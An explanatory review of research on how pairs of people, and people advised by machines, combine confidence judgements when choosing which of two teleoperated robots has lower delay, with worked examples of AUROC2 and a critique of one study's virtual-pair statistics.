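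When these pairs disagreed about the lines, they adopted the more confident partner's answer only 58% of the time, or 61% after Koriat rescaled the confidence ratings, so they didn't simply defer to that partner. Argument evidently also affected their decisions, but in the same direction as confidence.

Koriat discusses an objection from Trouche and colleagues, who argue that in reasoning problems good arguments matter more than confidence. If one person can show that an answer is right, others often accept it however unsure that person was at first. The objection is sound for problems with a demonstrable solution, but not for judging which of two lines looks longer or judging by feel which of two robots responds faster. An operator can describe an impression of a robot but can seldom prove it on the spot.

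A rule for resolving disagreements doesn't help when both partners make the same mistake, as the rescue staff did with the World Trade Center video.

### Treating unequal partners as equals

Pairs could avoid the harm from a weak partner by giving that person less say, but people are reluctant to do so. Mahmoodi and colleagues ran joint decision experiments in Denmark, Iran and China and found that partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight, however much they differed in ability. This equality bias persisted when the researchers told people about the gap, and when people could earn money by making the pair more accurate. In Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), Bahrami gives the example of a household choosing its utility suppliers, where people tend to count every view equally even if one of them understands money far better.

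The review *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that the bias may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for a difficult decision. Either motive could affect a crew operating a robot, since its members have to keep working together and can lose the robot if they choose wrongly.

When one partner is much less accurate than the other, how they communicate affects how much their joint decisions suffer. In their 2012 experiments, Bahrami and colleagues gave the weaker member of each pair a noisier display on every trial, which kept the difference between partners large and constant. Fifteen pairs who talked did worse than their better member (p = 0.03), even though they saw on the screen after each trial who had been right. Another 15 pairs could not talk and saw only each other's ratings on a five-point scale. They did about as well as their better member, and significantly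 better than the pairs who talked. The researchers suspect that people in conversation assume their partner's opinion is as reliable as their own, or feel obliged to treat it that way.

The opposite advice applies to equal partners. When both people saw the same clear displays, pairs who talked gained the most. Pairs who only exchanged ratings showed a smaller benefit, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). Doing both worked less well than only talking, possibly because filling in a rating distracted from the conversation. No method was best for every pair, so a crew would need some idea of how well matched its members were before choosing one.

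### Confidence matching

Even equally able partners may use a confidence scale differently. Suppose one operator rates their confidence in most choices as 4 or 5 out of 5, and the other, who is just as accurate, gives mostly 2s or 3s. MCS would almost always select the first operator's choice, so the second's judgment would rarely affect the result. Koriat dealt with this by rescaling the ratings afterwards. People make a similar adjustment themselves, as partners' average ratings move closer together over repeated choices, which psychologists call confidence matching.

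In 2017, Bang and colleagues described confidence matching, in which partners come to report similar levels of confidence. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) summarise the experiment in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*. Partners saw each other's answers and confidence ratings, and the computer automatically took the more confident answer. Matching worked well for partners of similar ability because it gave them similar influence. The gains were smaller when ability differed, because the weaker partner's ratings then carried as much weight as the stronger one's.

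Bang and colleagues' 2014 paper describes an analysis of the conversations from the original contrast experiments. Pairs who settled on the same kind of expression for their confidence, such as "very sure" and "slightly sure", gained more from working together than pairs in which one person talked about being sure and the other about knowing.

People who match a partner's confidence may be changing how confident they feel, or only what they report. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* (2025) found that people sometimes do change how sure they feel. In *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, 27 people in two experiments judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, paired with computer programs they believed were human. With a confident partner, people gave higher confidence ratings and answered faster, but they were no more accurate.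 Their pupils were also smaller between trials, which is consistent with a real drop in uncertainty, although effort and arousal also affect pupil size.

When partners match each other's confidence, their ratings can become less informative, because each rating partly reflects how confident the other person sounds. Two operators who have worked together all day may both sound certain for reasons unrelated to the robots.

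Blanchard and colleagues tested whether matching ratings helps when people can also talk. People in 105 pairs answered general knowledge questions alone, after seeing their partner's answer and rating, and after a discussion. Partners' ratings converged both with and without discussion, but stronger matching predicted larger gains in accuracy only when partners saw ratings without talking. Those who talked could ask for reasons, so they needed a common scale less.

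Discussion raised accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points over the same people's individual answers, and seeing ratings raised it by about 5 to 9, depending on how confident the partners generally were. These gains don't show that pairs did better than their better partner, because the comparison is with both partners' individual answers. The scores were also rough, since each came from only 10 questions.

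### Reaching a joint decision quickly

Talking takes time that operators may not have. When Koriat's pairs disagreed, they discussed the lines for an average of 73 seconds. Even in the contrast task, where people had much less to discuss, a joint decision took about 14 seconds.

MCS is much quicker, but each person still has to give a rating. Bang and colleagues tried a rule that needs no ratings and takes whichever answer came first, because people usually respond faster when they are sure. It beat the better member in only 5 of the 29 pairs and was clearly less accurate than MCS, although a programming error had spoiled some of the response times and may have made the rule look worse than it is. A more basic problem for operators is that the link between speed and confidence can reverse under time pressure, as Bang and colleagues note, so the rule would favour the less confident partner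 when a crew was in a hurry.

A more promising method lets partners feel each other's confidence through their hands. Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2019), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, repeated the contrast task with 17 pairs who could neither see nor hear each other. Each person first answered privately by pushing a motorised handle left or right. When their answers differed, the computer linked the handles and the partners had to choose again. Each could then feel how hard the other was pushing, and a single cursor showed the average of their movements.

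Pairs with similar sensitivities did better than their better member, and pairs with very different sensitivities did worse, as confidence sharing predicts. Joint decisions took an average of 2.9 seconds, compared with 13.9 seconds for pairs who talked in the earlier research. This comparison is approximate because the 13.9-second average came from only five pairs and neither experiment asked people to hurry.

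The partners seem to have conveyed confidence through the handles by when and how hard they pushed. The partner whose answer prevailed pushed harder, with an average peak force of 0.75 newtons against 0.43. The direction in which a handle first moved a short way from the centre predicted 88.5% of the joint choices. The partners may still have done more than follow whoever moved first. Joint decisions took over three times as long as individual ones (0.9 seconds), which Pezzulo and colleagues take as a sign that the partners were negotiating.

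Two operators who already have their hands on the controls could use a method like this to settle a disagreement without stopping to talk. It suits choices between two clear options that can be matched to left and right, such as which of two robots to send. The partners can't use it to explain their reasons, and it doesn't protect against a much weaker partner or a mistake they both make.

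## How can we tell whether a confidence report is informative?

Maximum confidence slating settles a disagreement by comparing two confidence ratings, so it works only if people tend to give higher ratings when they are right. Researchers can measure how strongly an operator's ratings show this tendency, but they first have to separate it from two other properties that are easily mistaken for it.

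Suppose an operator picks the better of two robots 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence after every choice. The operator is perfectly calibrated, because their stated confidence matches how often they are right. But the rating doesn't help in choosing between answers, because it is the same whether the operator is right or wrong. This operator has no metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which a decision maker's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

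Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe nearly the opposite case. A woman gets 60% of general knowledge questions right. She reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, far above her accuracy, so she is badly calibrated. Yet someone who knew her habits could tell from the rating alone whether she was right.

The other property is rating bias, a general tendency to give high or low ratings. When people state probabilities, a tendency towards high ratings appears as overconfidence. The bias is harder to interpret on a scale without probabilities. Fleming and Lau point out that researchers can check a stated 70% against how often the person is right, but a rating of 4 means little outside its experiment.

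Some common scores mix these properties. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Fleming and Lau's overconfident woman would score 0.26. Someone equally accurate who always said "60%" would do better, at 0.24, although those ratings could never help anyone choose between two answers. Researchers need a score for separation alone to predict whether MCS will work.

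### Building AUROC2 from a table

AUROC2 is such a score: the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve. "Type 2" means that the judgement is about one's own answer, not the outside world. Suppose an operator makes 100 choices and rates their confidence in each as high or low.

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 | 30 |

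The operator gave high confidence to 71% of the right answers (50 of 70) and 40% of the wrong ones (12 of 30). If confidence had nothing to do with being right, the two percentages would be about the same. To get the score, plot the share of wrong answers along the bottom of a graph and the share of right answers up the side, which gives one point at (0.40, 0.71). Then join that point by straight lines to the corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under the lines is:

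AUROC2 = 0.5 + (0.714 − 0.400) / 2 ≈ 0.66

Comparing answers directly gives the same number. There are 2,100 ways to pair one of the 70 right answers with one of the 30 wrong ones. The right answer has the higher rating in 900 of these pairs and the lower rating in 240, and the other 960 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 1,380 out of 2,100, or 0.66.

Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, explain a score of 0.85 as an 85% chance that a person gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. This is fair if ties count as half. Ties are common on a coarse scale, and in this example the right answer has a strictly higher rating only 43% of the time.

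AUROC2 does not depend on what the confidence ratings are called. The operator in the table was right on 81% of the high-confidence choices and 53% of the low-confidence ones. If the operator had called these levels "81%" and "53%", they would have been perfectly calibrated, whereas "95%" and "85%" would have made them overconfident at both levels, but AUROC2 would be 0.66 in either case.

### The four-point version in the robot studies

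In the robot experiments, participants chose one of four confidence ratings, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues worded as lowest, low, high and highest. Four ratings allow three places to draw the line between high and low confidence, and each gives a point on the graph. The table below splits the same operator's answers more finely.

| Rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers rated at least this high | Wrong answers rated at least this high |
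|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 25 | 3 | 36% | 10% |
| 3 | 25 | 9 | 71% | 40% |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 89% | 70% |
| 1 (lowest) | 8 | 9 | 100% | 100% |

The area under the line through all these points is 0.70. It is larger than before because the finer scale includes differences within the high and low categories. Nguyen and colleagues also add 0.5 to each of the eight counts before calculating the area, a standard precaution in case a participant never uses one of the ratings. Here it would lower the area to 0.69.

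People who did the robot task alone scored between 0.45 and 0.85, averaging 0.65, so the operator in these tables is fairly typical.

The robot papers call this score "confidence calibration", and by "well calibrated" they mean having a high AUROC2. The study of human-machine pairs defines calibration in the ordinary sense, as a match between stated probability and actual frequency, but then measures it with AUROC2. In this usage, the operator who always says "70%" is poorly calibrated and Fleming and Lau's overconfident woman is perfectly calibrated. Nobody could measure ordinary calibration from these ratings anyway, because "high confidence" doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

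Nguyen and colleagues also excluded anyone who gave the same confidence rating on more than 95 of the 100 trials, because they thought such people were probably not paying attention. That is reasonable in an online experiment, but a real crew might include an operator who rates this way.

### What the score leaves out

AUROC2 depends on how well someone does the task as well as on how well they know when they are right. Someone who is purely guessing gets some answers right by luck but has no way to tell which ones. The score tends to rise as the task gets easier. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data and found that AUROC2 increased strongly between the hardest and easiest conditions, with an average effect size of about 2.3. A high score may therefore just mean that the person had easy trials.

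For this reason, Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, advise researchers to match performance before comparing people's scores. The robot experiments approximately match performance by adjusting the difficulty. After two right answers in a row, the difference between the robots' delays shrinks by 20 milliseconds, and after a mistake it grows by the same amount. This keeps most people near 70% correct.

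The adjustment creates a different problem, because each person now has a mixture of easy and hard trials. Rahnev and Fleming (2019) give an extreme example in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*. Half the trials are impossible, so people get 50% of them right, and the other half are obvious, so people get them all right. Anyone can report low confidence on the impossible trials and high confidence on the obvious ones, which would give them an AUROC2 of 0.83 even though they can't tell which of their guesses were right.

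This matters for MCS because the rule compares two people's ratings of the same choice. Two partners facing that mixture would agree on every obvious trial and disagree only on impossible ones. Both would report low confidence on those trials, so the rule would have no basis for choosing between their answers, and their high scores would not benefit the pair.

Real mixtures of difficulty levels are much milder. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed data from 31 people doing a contrast task with the same kind of adjustment. AUROC2 was 0.034 higher when they included every difficulty level than when they used only each person's most common one. The inflation in the robot task could be larger or smaller, but 0.034 is about a third of the gap between Nguyen and colleagues' cut-offs for "well calibrated" (above 0.65) and "poorly calibrated" (below 0.55).

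Chance matters more when sorting people into these groups. With 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, the standard error of the score is about 0.05, so an operator whose true score is 0.60 could easily be placed in either group. Each participant in the robot studies did 100 trials, which is Rahnev's minimum, but he recommends at least 400 for comparing individuals. People also vary from day to day. In a dataset of 70 people tested on six days, even the most stable of the 17 measures had a test-retest reliability of only 0.53 when he calculated it from 100 trials, where 1 would mean that people's scores stayed exactly the same. Group averages can still be compared despite this much noise, but one session is a poor basis for deciding which operator's confidence to trust.

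AUROC2 is better described as fairly resistant to bias than as "bias-free", the term used in Nguyen and colleagues' study of human-machine pairs and by Katyal and Fleming. In theory, a tendency to give high or low ratings shouldn't change the area under the curve. Rahnev tested this by recoding people's ratings to create an artificial bias, and AUROC2 rose moderately when the ratings were biased high (an effect size of about 0.5).

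To compare people's self-knowledge fairly, researchers often use the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. d′ measures how well a person tells two options apart relative to the noise in their impressions. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. An M-ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the choice was lost by the time the person rated their confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains that the measure needs a task with two options. Choosing between two robots meets this requirement.

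The M-ratio depends much less on performance than AUROC2 does, and Rahnev considers it a good default, though none of the 17 measures did well on every test. It becomes unstable when people are close to guessing, and mixing trials of different difficulty also inflates it. With 100 trials, its test-retest reliability was only 0.23.

AUROC2 is arguably the more relevant of the two for predicting whether MCS will help. If an operator's ratings are more informative because the operator is good at the task, the pair still benefits. The pair needs to know how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones at a given level of difficulty, so the score is best calculated from trials that are all equally hard. AUROC2 also suits machine partners because it requires only answers and confidence ratings. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), for example,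 applies it to the confidence that language models state in their diagnoses, and measures their bias separately.

### Why MCS also needs a common scale

MCS compares one partner's confidence ratings with the other's, so both partners' ratings must be informative and a given rating must mean the same thing whichever partner gives it. AUROC2 can't show whether the second condition is met, because it only compares ratings from the same person.

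A simple calculation shows how much each requirement contributes. Take two partners who are each right with probability p, make unrelated mistakes, use the scale in the same way and face equally hard choices. They are both right with probability p² and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When they disagree, one rating belongs to a right answer and the other to a wrong one, so the chance that the right answer has the higher rating is simply AUROC2, with ties settled by a coin flip. The pair's accuracy is:

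p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC2

If both partners are right 70% of the time, the pair is right about 77% of the time when each partner's AUROC2 is 0.66, but only 70% of the time when it is 0.5.

The gain also disappears if one partner's ratings are always higher than the other's. MCS then always selects that partner's answer, so the pair's accuracy returns to 70% even though both partners still have an AUROC2 of 0.66.

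Calibration is one way to give both partners a common scale. If both state probabilities and both are well calibrated in the ordinary sense, "80%" means the same from either of them. Two people who exaggerate in exactly the same way also have a common scale, because the exaggeration doesn't change which rating is higher.

Calibration can also prevent harm when the ratings are otherwise uninformative. Suppose one operator is right 70% of the time and always says "70%", while another is right 60% of the time and always says "60%". MCS always follows the better operator, so the pair is right 70% of the time, the same as that operator alone. If the weaker operator always says "90%" instead, MCS always follows that operator and the pair's accuracy falls to 60%.

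Turning an inner sense of certainty into a rating is difficult, and Bang and colleagues call this the "mapping problem". Rescaling both partners' ratings to the same average and spread helps only when the partners are about equally accurate.

The common scale is probably the easier of the two requirements to meet. In the six-day dataset, people's average confidence had a test-retest reliability above 0.86, even when Rahnev calculated it from only 50 trials. A crew could therefore estimate each operator's tendency toward high or low confidence in a short session and correct for it, using the operator's accuracy to decide how confident they should be on average. With a machine partner, the machine could adjust instead. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that decision support systems adapt their confidence to the person they work with.

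## Do two people choose better when they have driven the robots themselves?

Two people probably do choose slightly better when they have driven the robots themselves. When researchers paired the answers of people who had each driven the same kinds of simulated robots, the more confident answer was right more often than the better driver's. The advantage disappeared when one driver was much better than the other, or when neither driver's confidence helped predict whether their answer was right. The partners never met, and the published statistics overstate the certainty of the result.

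Judging a robot's control delay is harder than the contrast task, in which people only had to look. Nguyen and colleagues give three reasons in their August 2025 study of human-machine pairs: the delay is hidden, its effects unfold over time, and the operator has to act to learn anything about it. Delay shows only when a command changes, so someone who keeps stopping and turning probably learns more than someone who drives straight ahead. Two drivers may therefore disagree because one of them tested the delay better.

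Earlier research on several people operating one robot combined their movements, not their opinions about which robot to use. Nguyen and colleagues recount in their paper on pairs of people that Goldberg's team let people steer an industrial arm together over the internet, and that the groups did better than individuals in noisy conditions.

### Six seconds with each robot

Nguyen and colleagues presented their experiment at the Human-Robot Interaction conference in Melbourne in March 2025. They recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies.

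In each trial, the participant drove two robots that looked identical. They used four keys to move the first robot forward or back and turn it left or right, trying to steer through a narrow gap towards a traffic cone. After six seconds, the simulator returned to the starting position and the participant drove the second robot. The participant then chose the robot with the lower delay and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The simulator randomly selected one of six starting positions and one of four doorway layouts for each trial. Everyone did five practice trials and then 100 real ones. Sessions took 1.2 hours on average.

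One of the two robots always had a delay of 50 milliseconds, while the other's was 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150 milliseconds. At half a metre per second, the smallest difference in delay changes where a robot stops by one centimetre, and the largest by five. Participants worked online, so lag in their own equipment may have added to the delays.

The trials got harder after two right answers in a row and easier after each mistake. This procedure settles at the difficulty where the next change is equally likely to make the trials harder or easier, so the chance of two right answers in a row is one half. The chance of a single right answer is then √0.5, or about 71%. Participants averaged slightly lower, at 67%.

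The researchers dropped anyone who was right less than 65% of the time or who gave almost every answer the same confidence rating. That left 80 people, with an average age of 37. The accuracy cut-off makes sense for an online study, where some people don't try, but it also removes people who tried but couldn't feel even the largest difference in delay. The results therefore apply only to people who can do the task reasonably well.

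### Turning 80 people into 3,160 pairs

The participants all worked alone. Nguyen and colleagues then paired each of the 80 participants with every other, giving 3,160 virtual pairs (80 × 79 / 2). For each pair, they looked for trials in which both people had faced the same two delays, such as 50 and 70 milliseconds, and treated these trials as if the two had chosen together.

In their example, one person had 20 trials with those delays and the other had 15. Pairing each of one person's trials with each of the other's would give 300 combinations. The researchers halve this to 150 without saying why. Either way, they use each trial many times.

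The analysis uses only the 1,932 of these 4,148 virtual joint trials (47%) in which the partners disagreed. Two people who are each right 67% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would disagree on 44% of trials, so the partners' mistakes seem to have been largely unrelated.

However, it isn't clear whether the counts of 4,148 joint trials and 1,932 disagreements cover one pair or all 3,160. The paper says the disagreements required joint decisions "for this dyad", which suggests one pair. But under the halving rule, one pair could produce 4,148 joint trials only if both people had spent around nine-tenths of their session at the same difficulty, which the adjustment procedure makes very unlikely. If the counts cover all the pairs, there was less than one disagreement per pair, too few to give each pair its own accuracy score. Readers therefore can't tell how much data each pair's result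 is based on.

Koriat built his virtual pairs more cautiously than Nguyen and colleagues did. He put no one in more than one pair, and everyone saw the same displays in the same order. In Nguyen and colleagues' pairs, only the delays were the same for both partners. One partner might have had an easy doorway and the other an awkward one, and each saw only the movements that their own key presses produced.

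### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. In 100 choices, they will both be right in 49 and both be wrong in 9. The way they combine their answers matters only in the other 42, where they disagree.

| How the pair settles its 42 disagreements | Right answers among the 42 | Pair's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Take the less confident answer | 15 | 64% |
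| Flip a coin | 21 | 70% |
| Take the more confident answer (MCS) | 27 | 76% |
| Always pick correctly | 42 | 91% |

If the more confident answer is right in 64% of disagreements, as assumed in the table, the pair's accuracy rises by six percentage points. Even perfect confidence ratings couldn't raise it above 91%, because no rule can correct the nine choices that both people got wrong.

Exactly one partner is right in every disagreement, so the accuracies of the more confident and the less confident answers add up to 100% (for example, 64% and 36%).

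Nguyen and colleagues report that the less confident answers did worse than random choices, and advise against favouring them. The advice is sound, but the finding is not separate evidence, because once the more confident answers are right more than half the time, the less confident ones must be right less than half the time. The tests comparing high confidence with random choice and random choice with low confidence have the same result, t = 33.48, as one would expect if random choice scored 50%. Elsewhere the paper describes low-confidence answers as comparable to random ones, which contradicts the second test.

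The same constraint applies to the better and worse members of a pair. When two equally good partners disagree, each is right half the time. Even a good driver's accuracy on disagreements alone will therefore be well below the roughly 70% that people achieve over all trials.

### MCS against the better driver

In 2024, Bhattacharyya and colleagues reported the first results from this task in a short symposium paper, without giving figures. MCS was significantly more accurate than the better member of the pair, but the benefit disappeared when both people's confidence was poorly related to their accuracy. Both papers describe 100 Prolific participants doing the same task and may well use the same data, so their agreement can't be counted as a replication.

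In the 2025 paper, MCS beat the better member over all the virtual pairs (t = 8.36, p < 0.0001). The t value is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, so it depends on the amount of data as well as on how much MCS helped.

The other tests give a rough idea of how much MCS helped. The comparison between the more and less confident answers has a t value of 62.06. If scores vary about equally from pair to pair under each rule, MCS's lead over the better member is about 13% of the gap between the more and less confident answers. If the more confident answers are right 64% of the time and the less confident ones 36%, that gap is 28 points, and MCS leads the better member by about 4 points on disagreements. Since people disagree on fewer than half of their choices, the lead is less than 2 points overall. This is plausible, since Koriat's pairs gained about 2 points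 on the contrast task. It is smaller than the six points in the example because real partners are seldom equal, which makes the better one harder to beat.

However, the p-value is much too small. The tests treat the 3,160 pairs as separate observations, but each person belongs to 79 of them, so one driver with unusually informative confidence ratings would improve 79 pairs. If the overlapping pairs carried no more information than 40 separate ones, the t value would fall from 8.36 to about 0.9, far from significant. That figure is too pessimistic, because using every combination averages out some of the luck in who partners whom. The true strength of the evidence lies somewhere between the two. Nguyen and colleagues could estimate it more closely from their existing data by resampling the 80 people many times and checking how often the advantage remains.

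The researchers call whoever had more right answers the better member. It is also unclear whether they judged this from the same disagreements that they then scored. If they did, luck would have inflated that person's score and set an unfairly high standard for MCS, which would make the result for MCS more impressive.

The conference paper's subtitle is "Two Heads are Better Than One". The *Clara Colombatto* page on dblp, an index of computer science publications, also lists a 2025 preprint by the same six researchers, "Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation: When are Two Heads Better Than One?" The preprint's title fits the findings better, because many of the pairs did not benefit.

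### When one driver is better

The gain from MCS shrank as the difference between the partners' success rates grew (r = −0.48). Pairs with equal success rates gained significantly more than pairs 5 points apart, and more than pairs 10 points apart. When the difference was more than 8 points, MCS did worse than the better partner.

A simple calculation gives about the same turning point. Suppose two people are right 74% and 66% of the time. In 100 choices, only the better one will be right in about 25, and only the weaker one in about 17. Always following the better driver would therefore settle about 60% of the disagreements correctly. MCS has to beat that 60%, whereas with equal partners it only has to beat 50%. The average participant had an AUROC2 of about 0.6, so the more confident answer would be right in roughly 60% of disagreements, and the gain would run out at a difference of about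 8 points.

The largest difference between any two partners was only 11 points. It would have been larger if the researchers had kept people who scored below 65%, and MCS might have done considerably more harm in pairs that included them.

Success rate is also an odd measure of skill in this task, because the procedure gives better drivers harder trials, which pulls everyone's rate towards 71%. Someone who can feel a difference of 30 milliseconds and someone who needs 80 could finish with the same score. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also compared the difficulty at which each person's trials levelled off. Partners who levelled off at the same difficulty gained more than partners who were 20 or 40 milliseconds apart, so the finding doesn't depend on using success rate.

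These tests have their own problems. Partners who settled at different levels have fewer trials in common, and those trials will often have been unusually easy for one or unusually hard for the other. The printed tests also seem to use more observations than there were pairs. One has 5,752 degrees of freedom, which is normally two less than the number of observations when comparing two groups. The researchers must have counted something other than the 3,160 pairs, but they don't say what.

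Pairs in which both people were below the average success rate gained more from MCS than pairs in which both were above it. In the more successful pairs, the benefit was clearest when the partners were closely matched. This is mildly encouraging for crews of average ability, though a pair that gains more may still be less accurate than a pair of better drivers.

Bang and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger performance gaps reduce the gain from MCS. Nguyen and colleagues cite that paper but describe their own result as the first observation of this pattern. It may be the first in a task where people drive robots. In the 2014 experiment, the similarity of the partners explained about half the variation in how much pairs gained. In the robot task, the difference in success rate explained less than a quarter (r² = 0.23). One would expect a weaker relationship when the task itself keeps success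 rates close together.

### When confidence is uninformative

To find out how much the quality of people's confidence matters, Nguyen and colleagues selected the 25 people with an AUROC2 above 0.65 and the 26 with an AUROC2 below 0.55, then compared three kinds of pair.

| Partners | Virtual pairs | Result | Printed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 0.65 | 288 | MCS beat the better member | t = 1.39, p < 0.0001 |
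| One above 0.65, one below 0.55 | 264 | MCS beat the better member | t = 10.86, p < 0.0001 |
| Both below 0.55 | 242 | The better member beat MCS | t = 6.08, p < 0.0001 |

The first test can't be right as printed. With 288 pairs, a t value of 1.39 gives a p-value of about 0.17, which is not significant. Either the t value or the printed p-value could be the misprint, but the t value is more likely. If it were correct, two people with informative confidence would gain far less than a pair in which only one person had it. That would contradict both the theory and the paper's finding that pairs with more informative ratings gain more. A slipped decimal point, with 13.9 printed as 1.39, would explain the mismatch, though this is a guess.

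Mixed pairs gain even though one partner's ratings are close to noise, because the other partner's ratings are informative enough to settle many disagreements correctly. The informative partner tends to give a high rating when they are right, which usually beats the other's rating, and a low one when they are wrong, so that the other's answer prevails.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose both partners are right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. An informative partner has an AUROC2 of 0.70. An uninformative partner uses each of the four ratings equally often, whether right or wrong. The pair flips a coin if the ratings tie.

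| Partners' confidence | Disagreements settled correctly | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Informative from both | 70% | 78% |
| Informative from one | 60% | 74% |
| Informative from neither | 50% | 70% |

A single informative partner therefore provides about half the benefit. The bottom row shows no loss because the partners are equally accurate. In a real pair one partner is usually more accurate, and settling disagreements at random loses that advantage, which explains why pairs with two uninformative partners did worse than their better member.

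The comparison exaggerates how well AUROC2 predicts success, because the researchers calculated it from the same trials on which they tested MCS. Someone whose high ratings happened to fall on right answers would get a high AUROC2, and those same ratings would make MCS more likely to select the right answer when their pairs disagreed. With only 100 trials per person, the effect of such luck is considerable. A fair test would measure people's confidence in one session and apply MCS to their choices in another. It would also show whether a crew could use AUROC2 to choose partners in advance.

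The problem is worse for another of the paper's findings, that a pair's combined AUROC2 is strongly correlated with its gain from MCS. The researchers calculated the combined AUROC2 by pooling both partners' ratings on trials where they disagreed and measuring how well high ratings went with right answers. MCS succeeds on those trials when the right answer has the higher rating. The two measures are nearly the same, so they were almost certain to be correlated.

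The paper also doesn't explain why it leaves out some of the possible pairs. The 25 people with informative confidence could form 300 pairs with one another, the 26 with uninformative confidence could form 325, and there could be 650 mixed pairs. The paper uses 288, 242 and 264 of these, respectively. Some partners may never have disagreed on the same delays, but that seems unlikely to be the reason for leaving out more than half of the mixed pairs.

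### Equal confidence ratings

On a four-point scale, partners who disagree will often give the same rating. MCS can't choose between them in that case, so researchers need a rule for breaking ties. Bang and colleagues picked one partner at random when raw ratings tied, and repeated the calculation 100 times to average out the effect of chance. Nguyen and colleagues don't say how they handled ties. They probably compared the raw ratings, since they don't mention rescaling them, which would have broken most ties.

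How the researchers handle ties could noticeably change the results. Two partners with the informative ratings assumed in the last table would tie in about 23% of their disagreements. MCS is right in 70% of all disagreements if a coin settles the ties, and in 76% of the remaining disagreements if the researchers discard them. The second figure is higher only because the hardest cases are missing. Giving ties to the better member would also raise the score, but it would require knowing who is better, which MCS isn't supposed to need.

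A crew also needs a rule for ties, and it can't discard the difficult cases. Tossing a coin is quick and doesn't reduce accuracy on average if the partners are equally good. If the crew knows that one operator is better, that person should decide.

### From virtual pairs to a crew

Virtual pairs can show that two sets of answers contain more information than one, but not that two people in a control room would use it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that status and beliefs about who is more competent can affect real joint decisions. Each participant also rated their confidence without knowing what anyone else thought, so confidence matching couldn't affect the ratings as it might in a crew.

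Conferring could also help. The unequal virtual pairs that lost accuracy in the robot task might have done better if the partners could have discounted the less informative ratings, as the real pairs in Bang and colleagues' experiment did.

Partners in a real crew would also share more evidence than these virtual partners did. If one person drives while the other watches, both see the same robot respond to the same commands, so a clumsy drive that hides the delay from one will probably hide it from the other. They would then make more of the same mistakes and disagree less often, so MCS would have less to correct. Crews can avoid this by having both people drive both robots, as the participants did, but the driving then takes 24 seconds instead of 12 unless they can drive at the same time.

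If two people take turns driving, a single operator could use those 24 seconds to drive each robot for twice as long. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. Koriat found that a second answer from the same person helps less than an answer from someone else, which favours the pair, but his participants only looked at lines and shapes. A driver with more time could try sharper turns and sudden stops, and might learn more than a partner could add.

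The experiment also did not vary the time available. Everyone drove for six seconds, the shortest drive that people seemed to need in a pilot study. Nguyen and colleagues mention no deadline for the choice or the confidence rating. With less time, people would make more mistakes and disagree more often. Two partners who are each right 60% of the time disagree on 48% of their choices, compared with 42% when each is right 70% of the time. More disagreement gives a second opinion more chances to help, but only if people in a hurry can still tell when they are likely to be right.

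## What happens when a machine advises and the operator decides under time pressure?

People usually decide better with a machine's advice than alone, and in one experiment the advice helped most when they were most rushed. But when the machine is more accurate than the person, the person's final decisions tend to be worse than the machine's would have been. Advice from a machine that is less accurate than the person can make the person's decisions slightly worse.

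An operator can over-rely on a machine's advice by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a decision support system picks the better of two robots 90 times in 100. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation gains the pair a right answer, and overriding a right one loses it one. The pair therefore does better than the machine alone only if the operator is right in more than half of the overrides. That is hard when only 10 of the 100 recommendations are wrong and nothing indicates which ones.

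The experiments that varied time pressure used tasks involving faces, luggage and logic puzzles, not robots. Like robot operation, these tasks require a quick choice on limited evidence.

### Two seconds to compare two faces

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 78 pairs of faces, which stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The participant answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The system was right on 92.3% of the pairs, and the researchers told participants so.

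| Viewing time | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain in points | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% |

Both the gain and the number of changed answers were significantly larger with 2 seconds of viewing time than with 10. People in a hurry made more mistakes initially, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. They did not necessarily trust it much more, since the published figures suggest that participants switched in roughly half of their disagreements at either viewing time.

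Participants got 21.1% of their final answers wrong, but would have got only 7.7% wrong by copying the system every time. Most of their errors therefore came from rejecting correct advice.

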